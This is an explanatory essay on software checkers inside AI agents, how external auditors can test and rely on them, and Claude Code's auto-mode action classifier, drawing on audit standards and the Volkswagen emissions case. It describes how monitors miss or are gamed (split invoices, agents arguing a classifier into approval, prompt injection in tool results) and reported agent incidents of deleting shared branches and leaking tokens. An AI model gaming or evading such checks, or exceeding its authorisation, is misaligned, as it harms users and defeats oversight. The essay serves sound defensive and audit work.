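# Internal audit functions in AI agents and how external auditors can rely on them

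## What an internal audit function in an AI agent is

An internal audit function is a component, inside or alongside some AI agents, that compares what the agent does with its rules and blocks or reports any violations. An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, connected to tools that let it act on other systems. *AudAgent* (2025), a paper on software that monitors how agents handle private data, similarly describes the model as making the decisions and the tools as connecting it to the outside world. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the actions agents now take this way, such as deleting files, sending messages and issuing payments. Because someone has to answer for these actions, someone has to check whether the agent followed its rules. An external auditor can do this by watching the agent directly, or by testing the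 internal audit function and then relying on its results.

A company might use an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads each invoice, looks up the supplier and instructs the bank to pay. It can pay up to $5,000 on its own, but larger payments need the finance manager's approval, and all payments must go to accounts on the supplier list. These rules are the agent's *policy*, which is the set of rules its developer, operator or user has told it to follow. (In reinforcement learning, "policy" means a system's mapping from situations to actions, and some papers on auditing agents use the word that way.) The *internal checker* is the part of the system that compares the agent's operations with the policy and blocks or reports deviations. The *external auditor* belongs to neither the developer nor the operator and gives an opinion on whether the agent follows its policy. The company's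 insurer might send one. *Reliance* means using the checker's results as evidence in place of some of the auditor's own inspection. Financial auditing has long had rules for this.

In most companies, internal audit is a department of people. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes it as a management function that reports directly to the board and gives independent assurance about governance, risk management and internal controls. A checker inside an AI agent is software, and it examines payments rather than governance. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), outside stakeholders and the public do not regard internal audits of AI systems as credible and independent. A checker that the developer built, runs and can retune is open to the same doubt, so an external auditor cannot rely on its reports alone. Independence comes in degrees, which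 *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) tries to grade.

The method of checking depends on the rule. A line of ordinary code can check "No more than $5,000 without approval", but checking "Pay only for goods that arrived" requires reading delivery notes, probably with another language model. *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) proposes combining the two methods. In its design, a structured file sets out what the agent may do, a trusted service signs a receipt for every action, and small "audit agents" compare the receipts with the file using fixed rules, a statistical classifier and a check of whether the agent's explanations fit its goals. The evidence for the design is thin. Gupta ran 150 test episodes, and the paper reports the false-alarm rate inconsistently, as under 7% in the text and 9% in the results table.

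Nian and colleagues allow three verdicts when comparing an action with the policy: the action complied, it violated the policy, or the record does not settle the matter. If the payment log has no field for the manager's approval, nobody can tell from the log whether a $9,000 payment broke the rule, however many other details it holds. They prove this in general and concede that the result is not deep, but it is the first thing an auditor has to consider.

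### Where the checker sits

The simplest arrangement is to check the action in the same conversation where it was taken. The agent pays the invoice, and the operator's software then asks it whether the payment followed the policy. The answer is a *self-report*, a model's own statement about its compliance. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a model rating its action in the same response and rating it in a later turn. In both cases, the model still has all the information it had when it acted, including any reasoning it produced for the action.

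The operator can instead open a new conversation with the same model, paste in the payment and ask for a verdict. The model then evaluates the payment as if someone else had made it. Khullar and colleagues use this fresh context as their baseline. They hold the action fixed and change where it appears, so a difference in the ratings must come from the change in presentation. But a fresh context does not remove the model's blind spots. Suppose a German supplier bills 9.000 euros, meaning nine thousand, and the model reads it as nine. A second copy of the model may well make the same mistake. A violation that the agent and checker both overlook for the same reason is called a *common-cause miss*.

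A third position is a separate model call inside the product, with its own instructions and often its own choice of model. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a reviewer of this kind. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that the roles are split because training pushes the main agent to finish the user's task, which puts it under pressure to treat an approval step as another obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, routes actions through a classifier in its auto mode. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that this mode would be standard on several of its plans, so checkers of this kind are already part of ordinary consumer software. A separate checker can still miss the same problems as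 the main agent for the same reasons, since it may come from the same developer and have learned from much the same data.

The developer's own monitoring is furthest from the agent. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes this monitoring for agents that AI companies use in their own research and engineering. Separate models read transcripts of what the agents did and flag suspicious activity, and human reviewers judge the flagged cases and decide what to do. This kind of monitor can compare many sessions, unlike a checker that sees only one conversation.

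### Before the action or after it

A checker that runs before a payment is made can stop it. But the checker can use only the information available by then, and each false alarm delays a legitimate payment. The check can be fast. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a program that intercepts an agent's tool calls and tests them against rules, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while the language model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond. A checker that writes out long reasoning will be slower.

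Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards is too late to prevent harm, but it can reveal problems that only show up across several actions. For example, if an agent settles an $8,000 invoice with two $4,000 payments on consecutive days, a checker that looks at one payment at a time will pass both. A review at the end of the week can catch the split, but by then the supplier has been paid. Because of this delay, GovAI wants companies to publish how long they take to detect harmful actions, as well as how often they detect them.

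Later review also depends entirely on the record. Reviewers cannot recover information that the system never stored, and a log that the agent or its operator can quietly edit is poor evidence. A *tamper-evident record* is a log in which any later alteration shows. One way to build one is to store with each entry a short mathematical fingerprint of the previous entry, so that changing one entry breaks the chain from there on. Digital signatures then let a third party verify the log without trusting the system that produced it. A system can check actions both before and after they happen, and the checker that intercepts a payment is also well placed to record it.

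### Inspecting behaviour or auditing the checker

An external auditor could in principle read everything, but at a minute each, a million payments would take one person about eight working years. The AI companies themselves read only a small fraction of what their agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) estimates from the companies' voluntary reports that OpenAI escalated between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its internal coding runs for review, and that people at Anthropic review about a millionth of agent activity or less.

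The usual substitute is a random sample, which works well for common violations. If 5% of payments broke the policy, a sample of 1,000 would contain about fifty violations and give the rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. Sampling works badly for rare violations, as the figures below show. Sampling from ordinary operation also leaves what *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) calls audit blind spots, which are situations that matter to the auditor but hardly appear in the logs. If the agent never received a forged invoice while the logs were running, more logs of the same kind will not show how it handles one, so someone has to test it with one.

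Auditing the checker means testing whether it would catch a violation if one occurred. The auditor inserts *planted violations*, which are made on purpose, and counts how many the checker catches. Real violations may be too rare to study, but the auditor can make as many planted ones as the budget allows. The auditor can also *re-perform* the check by repeating it independently on the same material and comparing the results.

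### Coverage, miss rate and false alarms

Three quantities describe a checker's performance. *Coverage* is the share of the agent's actions that the checker examines. The *miss rate* is the share of examined violations that it lets through, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of permitted actions that it flags or blocks. Engineers often call the last two the false-negative and false-positive rates, as does Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which adds that in practice a stricter checker misses less but interrupts more. The term "coverage" is used less consistently. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) uses it for the share of violations that a system detects, which combines how much the system examines with how accurately it judges, though an auditor needs to know each separately. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams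 and colleagues (2026) propose that outside evaluators assess what a company's monitors cover separately from how accurately they judge it.

The two combine simply, because the checker must examine a violation before it can recognise it:

share of violations caught = coverage × (1 − miss rate)

An invented example gives a sense of scale. The paying agent takes 1,000,000 actions in a year, and 100 of them are violations.

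An auditor who draws 1,000 actions at random and inspects each one perfectly has a 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000, or about 10%, chance of finding any violations. Finding none is weak evidence, because a clean sample of 1,000 is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with up to about 3,000 violations in the million. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, the auditor would need to inspect about 30,000 actions.

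Suppose the agent now has a checker with 90% coverage, a 20% miss rate and a 0.4% false-alarm rate, and that violations are equally common among the actions the checker examines and those it doesn't.

| | Violations | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| Examined and flagged | 72 | about 3,600 |
| Examined and let through | 18 | about 896,300 |
| Never examined | 10 | about 100,000 |

The checker catches 72 violations and misses 28, including 10 that it was never given to check. It also raises about 3,600 false alarms, so only about one flag in fifty is a real violation. Reviewing every flag for five minutes would take about 300 hours, while reviewing each of the million actions for one minute would take nearly 17,000.

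The auditor has to measure the checker's 20% miss rate. If the auditor plants 500 violations among the actions that the checker examines, and the checker misses 100 of them, the estimated miss rate is 20%. The standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about plus or minus 3.5 points. If coverage really is 90%, the checker catches somewhere between 69 and 75 of every 100 violations. The margin depends only on the number of planted violations and the miss rate, so it is the same however rare real violations are.

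The auditor can then estimate how many violations the agent committed. If people confirm that 72 of the year's flags are real violations, and the checker catches about 72% of violations, then the agent committed roughly 100. A random sample of 1,000 could not have produced an estimate close to that number.

Small tests deserve more suspicion than they usually get. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks its developers tried, but with so few trials, its true miss rate could still be about 6%.

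### What the test takes for granted

The margin of 3.5 points covers only sampling error. It applies to real violations only if the planted ones resemble them. Similarly, GovAI says that the staged attacks AI companies use to test their monitors are informative only if they resemble real attacks. Suppose that the checker misses 5% of crude violations, such as a $50,000 transfer to a stranger, and 60% of subtle ones, such as split invoices. An auditor who plants only crude violations will conclude that the checker catches about 86 in 100, but if the agent's real violations are all subtle, it catches 36.

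Planted violations also differ from real ones in a less obvious way, because they are usually stored examples that someone else wrote rather than the agent's own work. When the same model acts and checks, a test on stored examples may overstate how well the checker performs. Khullar and colleagues designed their experiments to test this.

Auditors need to measure coverage separately, because feeding planted violations straight into the checker shows its miss rate but nothing about the actions that never reach it. The share of *actions* examined is also not always a good guide to the share of *violations* examined, although the formula treats them as equal. In one illustrative snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, Codex's reviewer looked at 720 of 10,000 actions, or 7.2%, because the other 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer where the agent can do limited harm.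 If every violation involves leaving the sandbox, the reviewer examines all of them; if half take place inside, it examines half. Coverage can also overstate the share of violations examined. Charnock and colleagues warn that high coverage within one category of activity can leave important gaps elsewhere, and the checker misses any violation in those gaps, however high the average coverage. It is therefore sensible to measure coverage for each kind of action, starting with those that could do the most harm.

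A person must also see the transcripts that the monitor flags, and GovAI points out that later filters can discard them first. If the filters discard a tenth of the 72 genuine flags, about 65 remain, and an auditor who looks only at the checker's output will report too high a figure.

Even with all of this in order, reliance can fail through honest error or gaming. In an honest error, nobody is trying to get past the checker. The checker might misread a decimal point, or the agent and checker might both misread it. Anthropic's list of causes of dangerous actions by agents includes two such errors. The agent may go beyond what the user authorised in an effort to help, or may misjudge what an action will affect. In gaming, someone adapts behaviour to pass the check. The agent might split invoices because payments under $5,000 go through, an attacker might hide instructions in an invoice to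 hijack the agent, or a developer might tune the checker to the tests they expect the auditor to run.

Honest errors tend to recur at a similar rate while the agent and its work stay the same, so last month's miss rate is some guide to next month's. If the agent or its attacker is gaming the checker, violations shift to the kinds the checker is worst at catching, and last month's rate may describe a kind that no longer occurs. Planting 5,000 violations instead of 500 would cut the margin of error to about one percentage point, but it wouldn't solve this problem unless the people who write them try as hard to get past the checker as the agent or its attacker would.

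## Relying on internal checks in accounting and vehicle inspection

Financial auditors have to decide how far to trust their clients' own checks. A large company records millions of transactions a year, and an outside auditor with a fixed fee and a few months cannot inspect them all. The auditor can inspect a selection of transactions directly, which accountants call *substantive testing*, or first test the company's checks and, if they work, inspect fewer transactions. Two bodies write most of the rules for this choice. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) publishes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which many countries have adopted, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States.

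Both bodies distinguish controls from internal auditors. A *control* is a procedure that prevents or catches errors in the ordinary course of business, such as a finance manager's approval of every payment above $5,000. Internal auditors examine whether the controls work. The IAASB's *ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013) counts staff who do this as an internal audit function only if they are objective, competent and systematic, with quality control over their work. Otherwise, the external auditor must treat their checks as another control.

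By that definition, the checker inside an AI agent is a control, even if its developer calls it an auditor, because it screens payments as part of the payment process. A team at the developer that regularly tested the checker and reported to the board would be closer to internal audit. An external auditor can rely on either. A control need not be independent of management, because the external auditor will test it, but internal auditors have to be objective, because the external auditor will use their conclusions.

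### The audit risk model

Auditors work backwards from the chance of error they are willing to accept. *Audit risk* is the risk of giving the wrong opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement, which is one large enough to matter to the people who use them. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standards* divide it into three parts. *Inherent risk* is how prone an item is to misstatement before anyone considers the controls. *Control risk* is the risk that the company's controls will not prevent or detect the misstatement in time, and *detection risk* is the risk that the auditor's own procedures will not find it either. The PCAOB's standard on audit risk describes how these are related without giving an equation, but textbooks multiply them:

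audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5% and puts inherent risk at 80%. If the auditor ignores the controls, control risk is 100%, and detection risk can be at most 0.05 / (0.8 × 1), or about 6%. If the controls reduce control risk to 30%, the limit on detection risk rises to 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.3), or about 21%. The paying agent's checker in the earlier example missed 28 of 100 violations once coverage was taken into account, so its control risk would be about 28%.

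In a simplified audit, every item is either right or wrong, and the auditor draws items at random. The auditor has to draw enough items to keep the chance of seeing only correct ones within the permitted detection risk, so a higher limit lets the auditor draw fewer.

| Control risk | Permitted detection risk | Items to inspect if 5% are wrong | Items to inspect if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
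| 100% | 6.25% | 55 | 276 |
| 30% | 20.8% | 31 | 157 |

Relying on the controls cuts the inspection by a little over 40%. But under ISA 315 (Revised 2019), the IAASB's standard on assessing risk, an auditor who does not plan to test whether a control operates cannot count on it to reduce the assessed risk, however well designed it seems. The 30% is also a judgement. Many auditors use only "high", "moderate" and "low", and the formula can make a rough opinion look like a measurement.

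The multiplication also requires each figure to hold for the errors that got past the previous stage, which are likely to be the difficult ones. Suppose the errors that get past the control are mostly forged approvals, which would also fool the auditor half the time. Detection risk for them is 50%, however well the auditor does with ordinary errors, and audit risk is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 12%, rather than 5%. Checking a model's work with a copy of the same model has the same problem.

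### Testing whether a control works

The auditor starts with the control's design. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard on auditing internal controls, the auditor assesses whether the control could prevent or detect material errors and fraud if competent people with the proper authority ran it as intended. (An amended version of the standard takes effect on December 15, 2026.) The auditor usually does this with a walkthrough, following one transaction from its origin to the company's books and questioning the staff at each important step.

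A design test, in which someone reads the rule and thinks about how to get round it, can find faults that watching the control operate would not reveal. When the paying agent splits an invoice to stay under its $5,000 limit, the control that passes each payment has worked as written. An auditor who sampled a thousand such payments and compared each with the rule would find nothing wrong.

The auditor next tests whether the control operates as designed. The PCAOB ranks four ways of doing this, from weakest to strongest: asking the staff, watching them, inspecting the documents the control leaves behind, and re-performing the control. Asking is never enough by itself. The PCAOB points out in its standard on evidence that people may work differently when an auditor is watching. Inspection might turn up the finance manager's signature on a $9,000 payment, but the manager may have signed a whole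 stack unread. To re-perform the control, the auditor takes the same invoice, delivery note and supplier list and decides independently whether the payment deserved approval.

Testing a control on a single day gives little evidence about how it worked during the rest of the year. The PCAOB gives more weight to tests spread over a longer period, and to tests close to the date on which management assesses its controls. It also tells auditors to vary the timing and type of tests from year to year so that the company cannot predict them. ISA 330, the IAASB's standard on responding to risks, requires evidence of how the control was applied during the period, how consistently, and by whom. It lets auditors reuse earlier results for an unchanged control if they test it at least once every three audits, but they must test a control over a significant risk every year.

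### Fifty-nine items without a deviation

The number of items to test depends on how often the auditor can tolerate the control failing. Suppose the auditor wants to be 95% confident that the finance manager's approval is missing from at most 5% of large payments. If it were missing from exactly 5%, the chance that *n* randomly drawn payments all had approval would be 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 payments and 4.8% for 59. A sample of 59 with no missing approvals would therefore have less than a 5% chance of occurring if the true rate were 5% or higher. This is what auditors mean when they say that 59 items without a deviation support "at most 5% deviations" at 95% confidence.

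If one of the 59 approvals is missing, the upper limit rises to about 8%, and the auditor would need a sample of 93 with no more than one missing approval to get back to 5%. Good controls often fail this test. If only 1% of payments lack approval, a sample of 59 still has a 45% chance of including at least one of them. The PCAOB treats wrongly rejecting a good control as a matter of efficiency, because the auditor will usually respond by inspecting more transactions. Trusting a bad control is more serious, because nothing then prompts the auditor to look further.

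The same arithmetic applies to violations planted to test an agent's checker. If the checker catches all 59 planted violations, it probably misses no more than 5% of violations of that kind. To support a limit of 1%, it would have to catch all of 299 planted violations, and for 0.1%, all of nearly 3,000.

Testing the control also takes work, so relying on it doesn't always save effort overall. In the first column of sample sizes in the table above, reliance reduces the auditor's inspections by 24, but testing the control requires 59 items. In the second column, reliance reduces inspections by 119, which is more than the testing adds. The saving is greater when one control covers several accounts or when the auditor can test it with little work. ISA 330 requires auditors to test controls, whether or not this saves work, when direct inspection alone cannot supply enough evidence, for example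 when a company processes transactions automatically and keeps no record outside the system. The auditor of an agent that acts thousands of times an hour may well be in that position.

A larger sample does not help if it is drawn from the wrong records. The PCAOB explains in its standard on sampling that an auditor looking for unrecorded debts will not find them in the list of recorded debts, and should start from later payments instead. For the same reason, an auditor of the paying agent should draw the 59 payments from the bank statement rather than from the checker's log.

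### When the control is software

A fully automated control does not fail because someone is tired or absent, so the PCAOB lets auditors test it less often. If an auditor has tested the control once and can verify that nobody has changed it since, the auditor may conclude in later years that it still works without repeating the test. The PCAOB calls this *benchmarking*. The company must have effective controls over who can change its programs, and the auditor has to keep testing those. The auditor must also retest the automated control from time to time to renew the baseline.

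Benchmarking suits a language model much less well than it suits a line of code that compares a payment with $5,000. The PCAOB's conditions include a stable program that the auditor can identify exactly, but a developer may replace a checker's model or reword its instructions every few weeks. Even an unchanged checker can stop working when its inputs change. The PCAOB gives the example of a control built on the assumption that a file contains only positive amounts, which fails once someone starts posting negative ones. A language model depends on many more such assumptions, which nobody has listed.

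### Using the work of internal auditors

If the company's internal auditors have already tested the controls, the external auditor may be able to use their results. The IAASB sets three conditions: the internal auditors' position in the company must support their objectivity, they must be competent, and they must work in a systematic and disciplined way. The external auditor cannot use their work if they fail any one of these, so neither competence nor objectivity can make up for a lack of the other.

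Internal auditors' objectivity depends largely on their position in the organisation. The external auditor asks whether they report to the board or have direct access to it, whether the board oversees decisions about their employment, whether they have other duties in the business, and whether management restricts what they can tell the external auditor. The IAASB considers reporting to management a significant threat to objectivity unless other safeguards make up for it. The PCAOB also looks for policies that stop internal auditors from auditing departments where they recently worked or where their relatives hold important positions. An outsider could ask nearly all of these questions about a team that monitors an AI company's agents, beginning with who can overrule the team and whether it needs permission to share its findings.

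The external auditor may use internal audit work that meets the conditions, but not always to the same extent. The more judgement a task requires and the higher the risk of misstatement, the more of the work the external auditor has to do directly.

The external auditor alone is responsible for the opinion, so some judgements may not be handed over to internal auditors. These include how high the risks are, whether the tests were sufficient, whether the company's significant estimates are reasonable, and whether the company can stay in business. The IAASB gives the example of unpaid customer bills. An internal auditor working under the external auditor's supervision may check how overdue each bill is, but may not evaluate whether the company has set aside enough money for bills that customers will never pay. Internal auditors also may not choose the external auditor's unannounced tests.

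An agent developer's monitoring team could similarly plant violations and count how many the checker catches. The external auditor would have to decide which violations matter, how many tests are enough and what miss rate is acceptable. If the developer also sets the pass mark, the auditor is merely passing on the developer's opinion.

The external auditor must also re-perform some of the internal auditors' work. An auditor who cannot examine the same items again may examine similar ones. The IAASB expects auditors to concentrate re-performance on areas where the internal auditors exercised the most judgement or where the risk is highest, and does not require it in every area. It considers re-performance more persuasive than interviewing the internal auditors, watching them or reading their files.

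The American rules on internal auditors, AS 2605, are about two decades older than ISA 610 (Revised 2013). They first applied to accounting periods ending after December 15, 1991, when much of the work they describe was done on paper. The IIA, the internal auditors' professional institute, has urged the PCAOB to prioritise modernising them. The institute has an interest in external auditors relying more on its members' work, but a text from 1991 very likely needs some revision.

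### Power's objection

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting professor Michael Power argued that auditing had drifted from its purpose, as auditors increasingly examined systems of control and spent less effort on what those systems controlled. A factory could earn a certificate for its quality-management system without anyone checking whether its products were good. Organisations learned to produce the records auditors wanted to see, and the audits reassured outsiders without telling them much. His argument covered hospitals, universities and public services as well as companies. He thought this process could also change the organisations themselves, because work that leaves a neat record tends to displace work that doesn't.

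The objection has some force for AI agents. A developer could show an auditor an elaborate checker, a full log and a 2% miss rate on a well-known set of test cases, and the auditor could approve all of it without reading what the agent did in actual use.

Accountants can reply that they never stop inspecting the transactions, even though the audit risk formula would sometimes let them stop. With inherent risk at 80%, a control risk below 6.25% makes the permitted detection risk more than 100%, so the auditor could meet the 5% target without inspecting anything. But ISA 330 requires the auditor to perform substantive procedures on every material class of transactions, account balance and disclosure, whatever the assessed risk. The PCAOB has a similar rule for significant accounts.

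That reply is right in principle, but it is overstated if it means that the external auditor personally tests everything. Under AS 2605, the PCAOB allows external auditors to decide, based on internal auditors' work, not to test certain less material items themselves if risk and subjectivity are low, as with prepaid expenses and additions to fixed assets. For material items with high risk or subjectivity, internal auditors' work can never entirely replace the external auditor's own tests. And "substantive procedures" can be fairly limited, since in some cases comparing this year's figures with expectations is enough. The standards ensure that someone outside the company examines the important results, but they don't set a minimum for how much that person must examine. Power's complaint about the balance of effort still holds, although his strongest examples come from fields with no such rule.

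### On-board diagnostics in cars

Vehicle inspection went further than accounting and, for many cars, dropped the direct test of the exhaust. Since the 1996 model year, new cars sold in the United States have carried a standard diagnostic system called OBD II. The engine's computer tests the emission controls while the car is in use. If it finds a fault that could push emissions beyond roughly 1.5 times the legal standard, it turns on a dashboard warning light and stores a fault code. A 2001 rule from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let states inspect these cars by reading the codes from the computer instead of measuring the exhaust at the tailpipe.

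The change made sense because a tailpipe test measures emissions for only a few minutes of driving, whereas the diagnostics run for as long as the owner drives the car. They can also detect leaking fuel vapour that never passes through the exhaust, and catch a failing part before emissions rise very far. But the computer mostly infers emissions from the condition of the parts. It might assess a catalytic converter, for instance, from oxygen readings on either side of it, without measuring the pollutants that come out.

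The owner of a failing car can easily cheat by erasing the fault codes shortly before the inspection. Readiness monitors help inspectors detect this. Each one records whether a particular self-test, such as the test of the catalytic converter, has finished since the memory was last cleared. Erasing the codes resets the monitors to "not ready", and the car must be driven normally under the right conditions to set them again. EPA guidance from 2001 allowed inspectors to accept one unready monitor on cars from the 2001 model year onwards and two on older ones. A car with more unready monitors does not pass, even if it has no fault codes, and the owner has to come back.

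Checkers in AI agents would benefit from a similar readiness record, which lists what the checker examined separately from what it found. "No violations found" can mean that the checker looked and found nothing or that it never ran, and an auditor cannot tell which from a log that records only violations.

Inspectors can cheat too, for example by plugging into a healthy car and recording the result as the failing car's. Federal rules on state inspection programmes provide for covert audits, in which an investigator brings in a car set up to fail and sees whether the inspector passes it. Manufacturers must also demonstrate, before a new model goes on sale, that the warning light comes on in test cars with worn or deliberately faulty parts. These demonstrations show that the diagnostics can recognise a broken part, but they don't test the assumption that a car with no broken parts is clean.

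### Volkswagen

Volkswagen sold cars for which that assumption was false. In a notice of violation dated September 18, 2015, the EPA accused the company of installing illegal software in about 482,000 diesel cars sold in the United States from model years 2009 to 2015. The software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and other signals to recognise an official emissions test. It ran the emission controls fully during the test but reduced their effectiveness on the road, where emissions of nitrogen oxides were 10 to 40 times the permitted level, depending on the type of driving.

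The diagnostics did not reveal this. According to the notice, the California Air Resources Board widened its tests of the cars partly to find out why their diagnostic systems were not detecting the increased emissions. No part of the cars was broken. They were running as programmed, and Volkswagen was responsible for both the software and the diagnostics meant to monitor it (Bosch supplied the control units). A self-test can only compare a car with its maker's account of how the car should behave, so if the maker has decided that the car should pollute, one would expect the test to report no faults.

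The states might not have caught these cars even if they had kept their tailpipe tests. The cars had passed the official laboratory test, which does measure the exhaust, because their software could detect the test. A tailpipe test at an inspection station might have been just as easy to detect. The PCAOB's warning that people may behave differently under observation also applies to these cars.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the emissions by measuring them on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had commissioned them to test diesel cars in the United States, where it expected strict limits to have made cars cleaner than in Europe. The researchers scanned three cars for fault codes, found none, then fitted portable measuring equipment and drove the cars on motorways, in cities and in the hills. Two of the cars, a Volkswagen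 Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat, had met the US standard for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory. On the road, according to the researchers' May 2014 report, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the standard and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally met the standard on the road.

The sample was only three cars, but a 15-fold difference needs little statistical analysis. The researchers used their own instruments, chose routes that were not part of any official test, and did not rely on anything the car's computer reported. Accountants would call this substantive testing, and it found the problem that both the self-test and the official examination had missed.

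The measurements did not explain the gap, and for more than a year Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. In December 2014 it recalled the cars for a software update. In the statement of facts accompanying its 2017 guilty plea, the company admitted that its employees had used the update to make the software better at distinguishing a test from normal driving, while telling regulators and customers that it would improve the cars. California tested the updated cars and found only a limited benefit. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted what it had done, after it became clear that the regulators would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. The researchers had found the discrepancy with some equipment and a few weeks of driving, but it took a regulator that could keep the cars off the market to make Volkswagen explain it.

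A week after issuing its notice, the EPA told car manufacturers in a letter that it might test any vehicle under normal driving conditions, in addition to the standard tests. Its officials declined to tell the manufacturers what the new tests would be.

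## The classifier that approves actions in Claude Code

Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It originally asked for permission before nearly every change, and many users seem to have stopped reading the requests. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of them, and in August that they approved 97%. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, so they don't agree to everything.

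In auto mode, a second model called the classifier makes these decisions instead. It is meant to stop incidents like those in Anthropic's internal incident log, in which agents deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to restructure a live database. Anthropic has published enough about the classifier for an outsider to start assessing its design and operation.

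### Which actions reach the classifier

Claude Code sorts actions into three tiers. The first contains commands the user has approved in advance and tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files. The second contains edits to files inside the project folder, which go ahead because the programmer can review them later through version control, software that records every change to a project. Only actions in the third tier go to the classifier. This tier contains everything else, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes outside the project.

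Advance approvals could leave a large gap in the classifier's coverage. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. Auto mode suspends the broad rules but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a project's tests. Anthropic acknowledges in its configuration guide that a narrow rule can let a destructive command through if the rule's author did not foresee every form the command could take. A company can suspend the narrow rules too, but then every shell command has to wait for the classifier.

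The tiers have also changed since March. The classifier now reviews changes to certain protected files even inside the project folder, according to *Permission modes*, Anthropic's current documentation for the product.

### A fast filter and a slower review

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model reads the conversation and the proposed action and answers with a single yes or no, under an instruction to block if in doubt. The action runs if the model allows it. Otherwise, in the second stage, the model reads the same material again, with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so Claude Code rarely needs the slower reasoning.

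Under its instructions, the model first compares the action with a list of block rules, then looks for an exception, and then checks whether the user authorised the action. In March the default list had more than twenty block rules, covering destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unfamiliar code or services, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. The exceptions were narrow, such as installing software that the project already lists as a requirement.

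Anthropic has since divided the block rules into hard and soft ones. No exception or user request can override a hard rule, and the built-in hard rule covers sending data outside the trusted environment. A listed exception or a sufficiently specific user request can override a soft rule. Asking Claude to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but asking it to force-push a particular branch does. The classifier also takes account of prohibitions, so it should block pushes if a user writes "don't push". However, Claude Code condenses long conversations to save space, and if the condensed version omits that message, the prohibition is lost.

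Companies and individual users can add their own rules or replace the built-in lists. The classifier ignores rules stored in a project's settings files, because otherwise a downloaded project could grant itself permissions. But a developer can still add an exception that overrides an employer's soft rule. An auditor who tests only the default rules therefore won't learn enough about a company that has changed them.

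### What the classifier cannot see

In the original design, the classifier read the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands themselves. Claude Code removed the rest of the agent's writing and all the results its tools returned. (The classifier now also reads the project's standing instructions to Claude.)

Anthropic removed the agent's prose from the classifier's input so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. For example, an agent about to delete a folder might write that the user had implicitly agreed, or that the folder was definitely its own, and this might lead the classifier to wrongly approve the deletion. Removing the prose may also reduce any bias a model has in favour of its own actions.

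Tool results are also dangerous, because attackers can plant instructions in a file or web page that the agent will read (*prompt injection*). The classifier never reads tool results, but if a planted instruction leads the agent to try to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier can detect that the user did not ask for this. A separate program scans the tool results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

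Anthropic compared this design with two alternatives. A classifier that read everything performed worse on the company's set of real violations, perhaps because the agent's account influenced it. One that read only the tool calls missed the fewest violations but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

This design leaves the classifier without some relevant facts. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found that ID in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Anthropic has restored some of the missing facts by having Claude Code collect them. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier.

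A more basic limit is that the text of a command may not reveal what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command damaged a file. Each task was paired with a safe version that had the same request and command but caused no damage. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% when the agent needed no approval. The researchers then replaced the classifier with their own checker, which first runs the command in an isolated copy of the project and shows a model the effects. Harm fell to 6.9%, although the same model was making the decisions.

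Neither the agent nor the classifier in this experiment ran on Anthropic's models, so the percentages don't describe the product people use. Wu and colleagues also built the test on which their own checker performed best. But the safe twins are a fair way to show that the problem was missing information. Their checker blocked 61.8% of the safe twins when it couldn't see the effects of the actions, and 1.0% when it could. An auditor planting violations could also include safe twins, to detect a checker that scores well by blocking everything.

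On a broader set of 682 tasks written by another group, auto mode reduced the harm rate from 19.7% to 14.8%, but it also reduced the share of tasks the agent finished safely from 57.4% to 44.0%.

### Subagents and repeated denials

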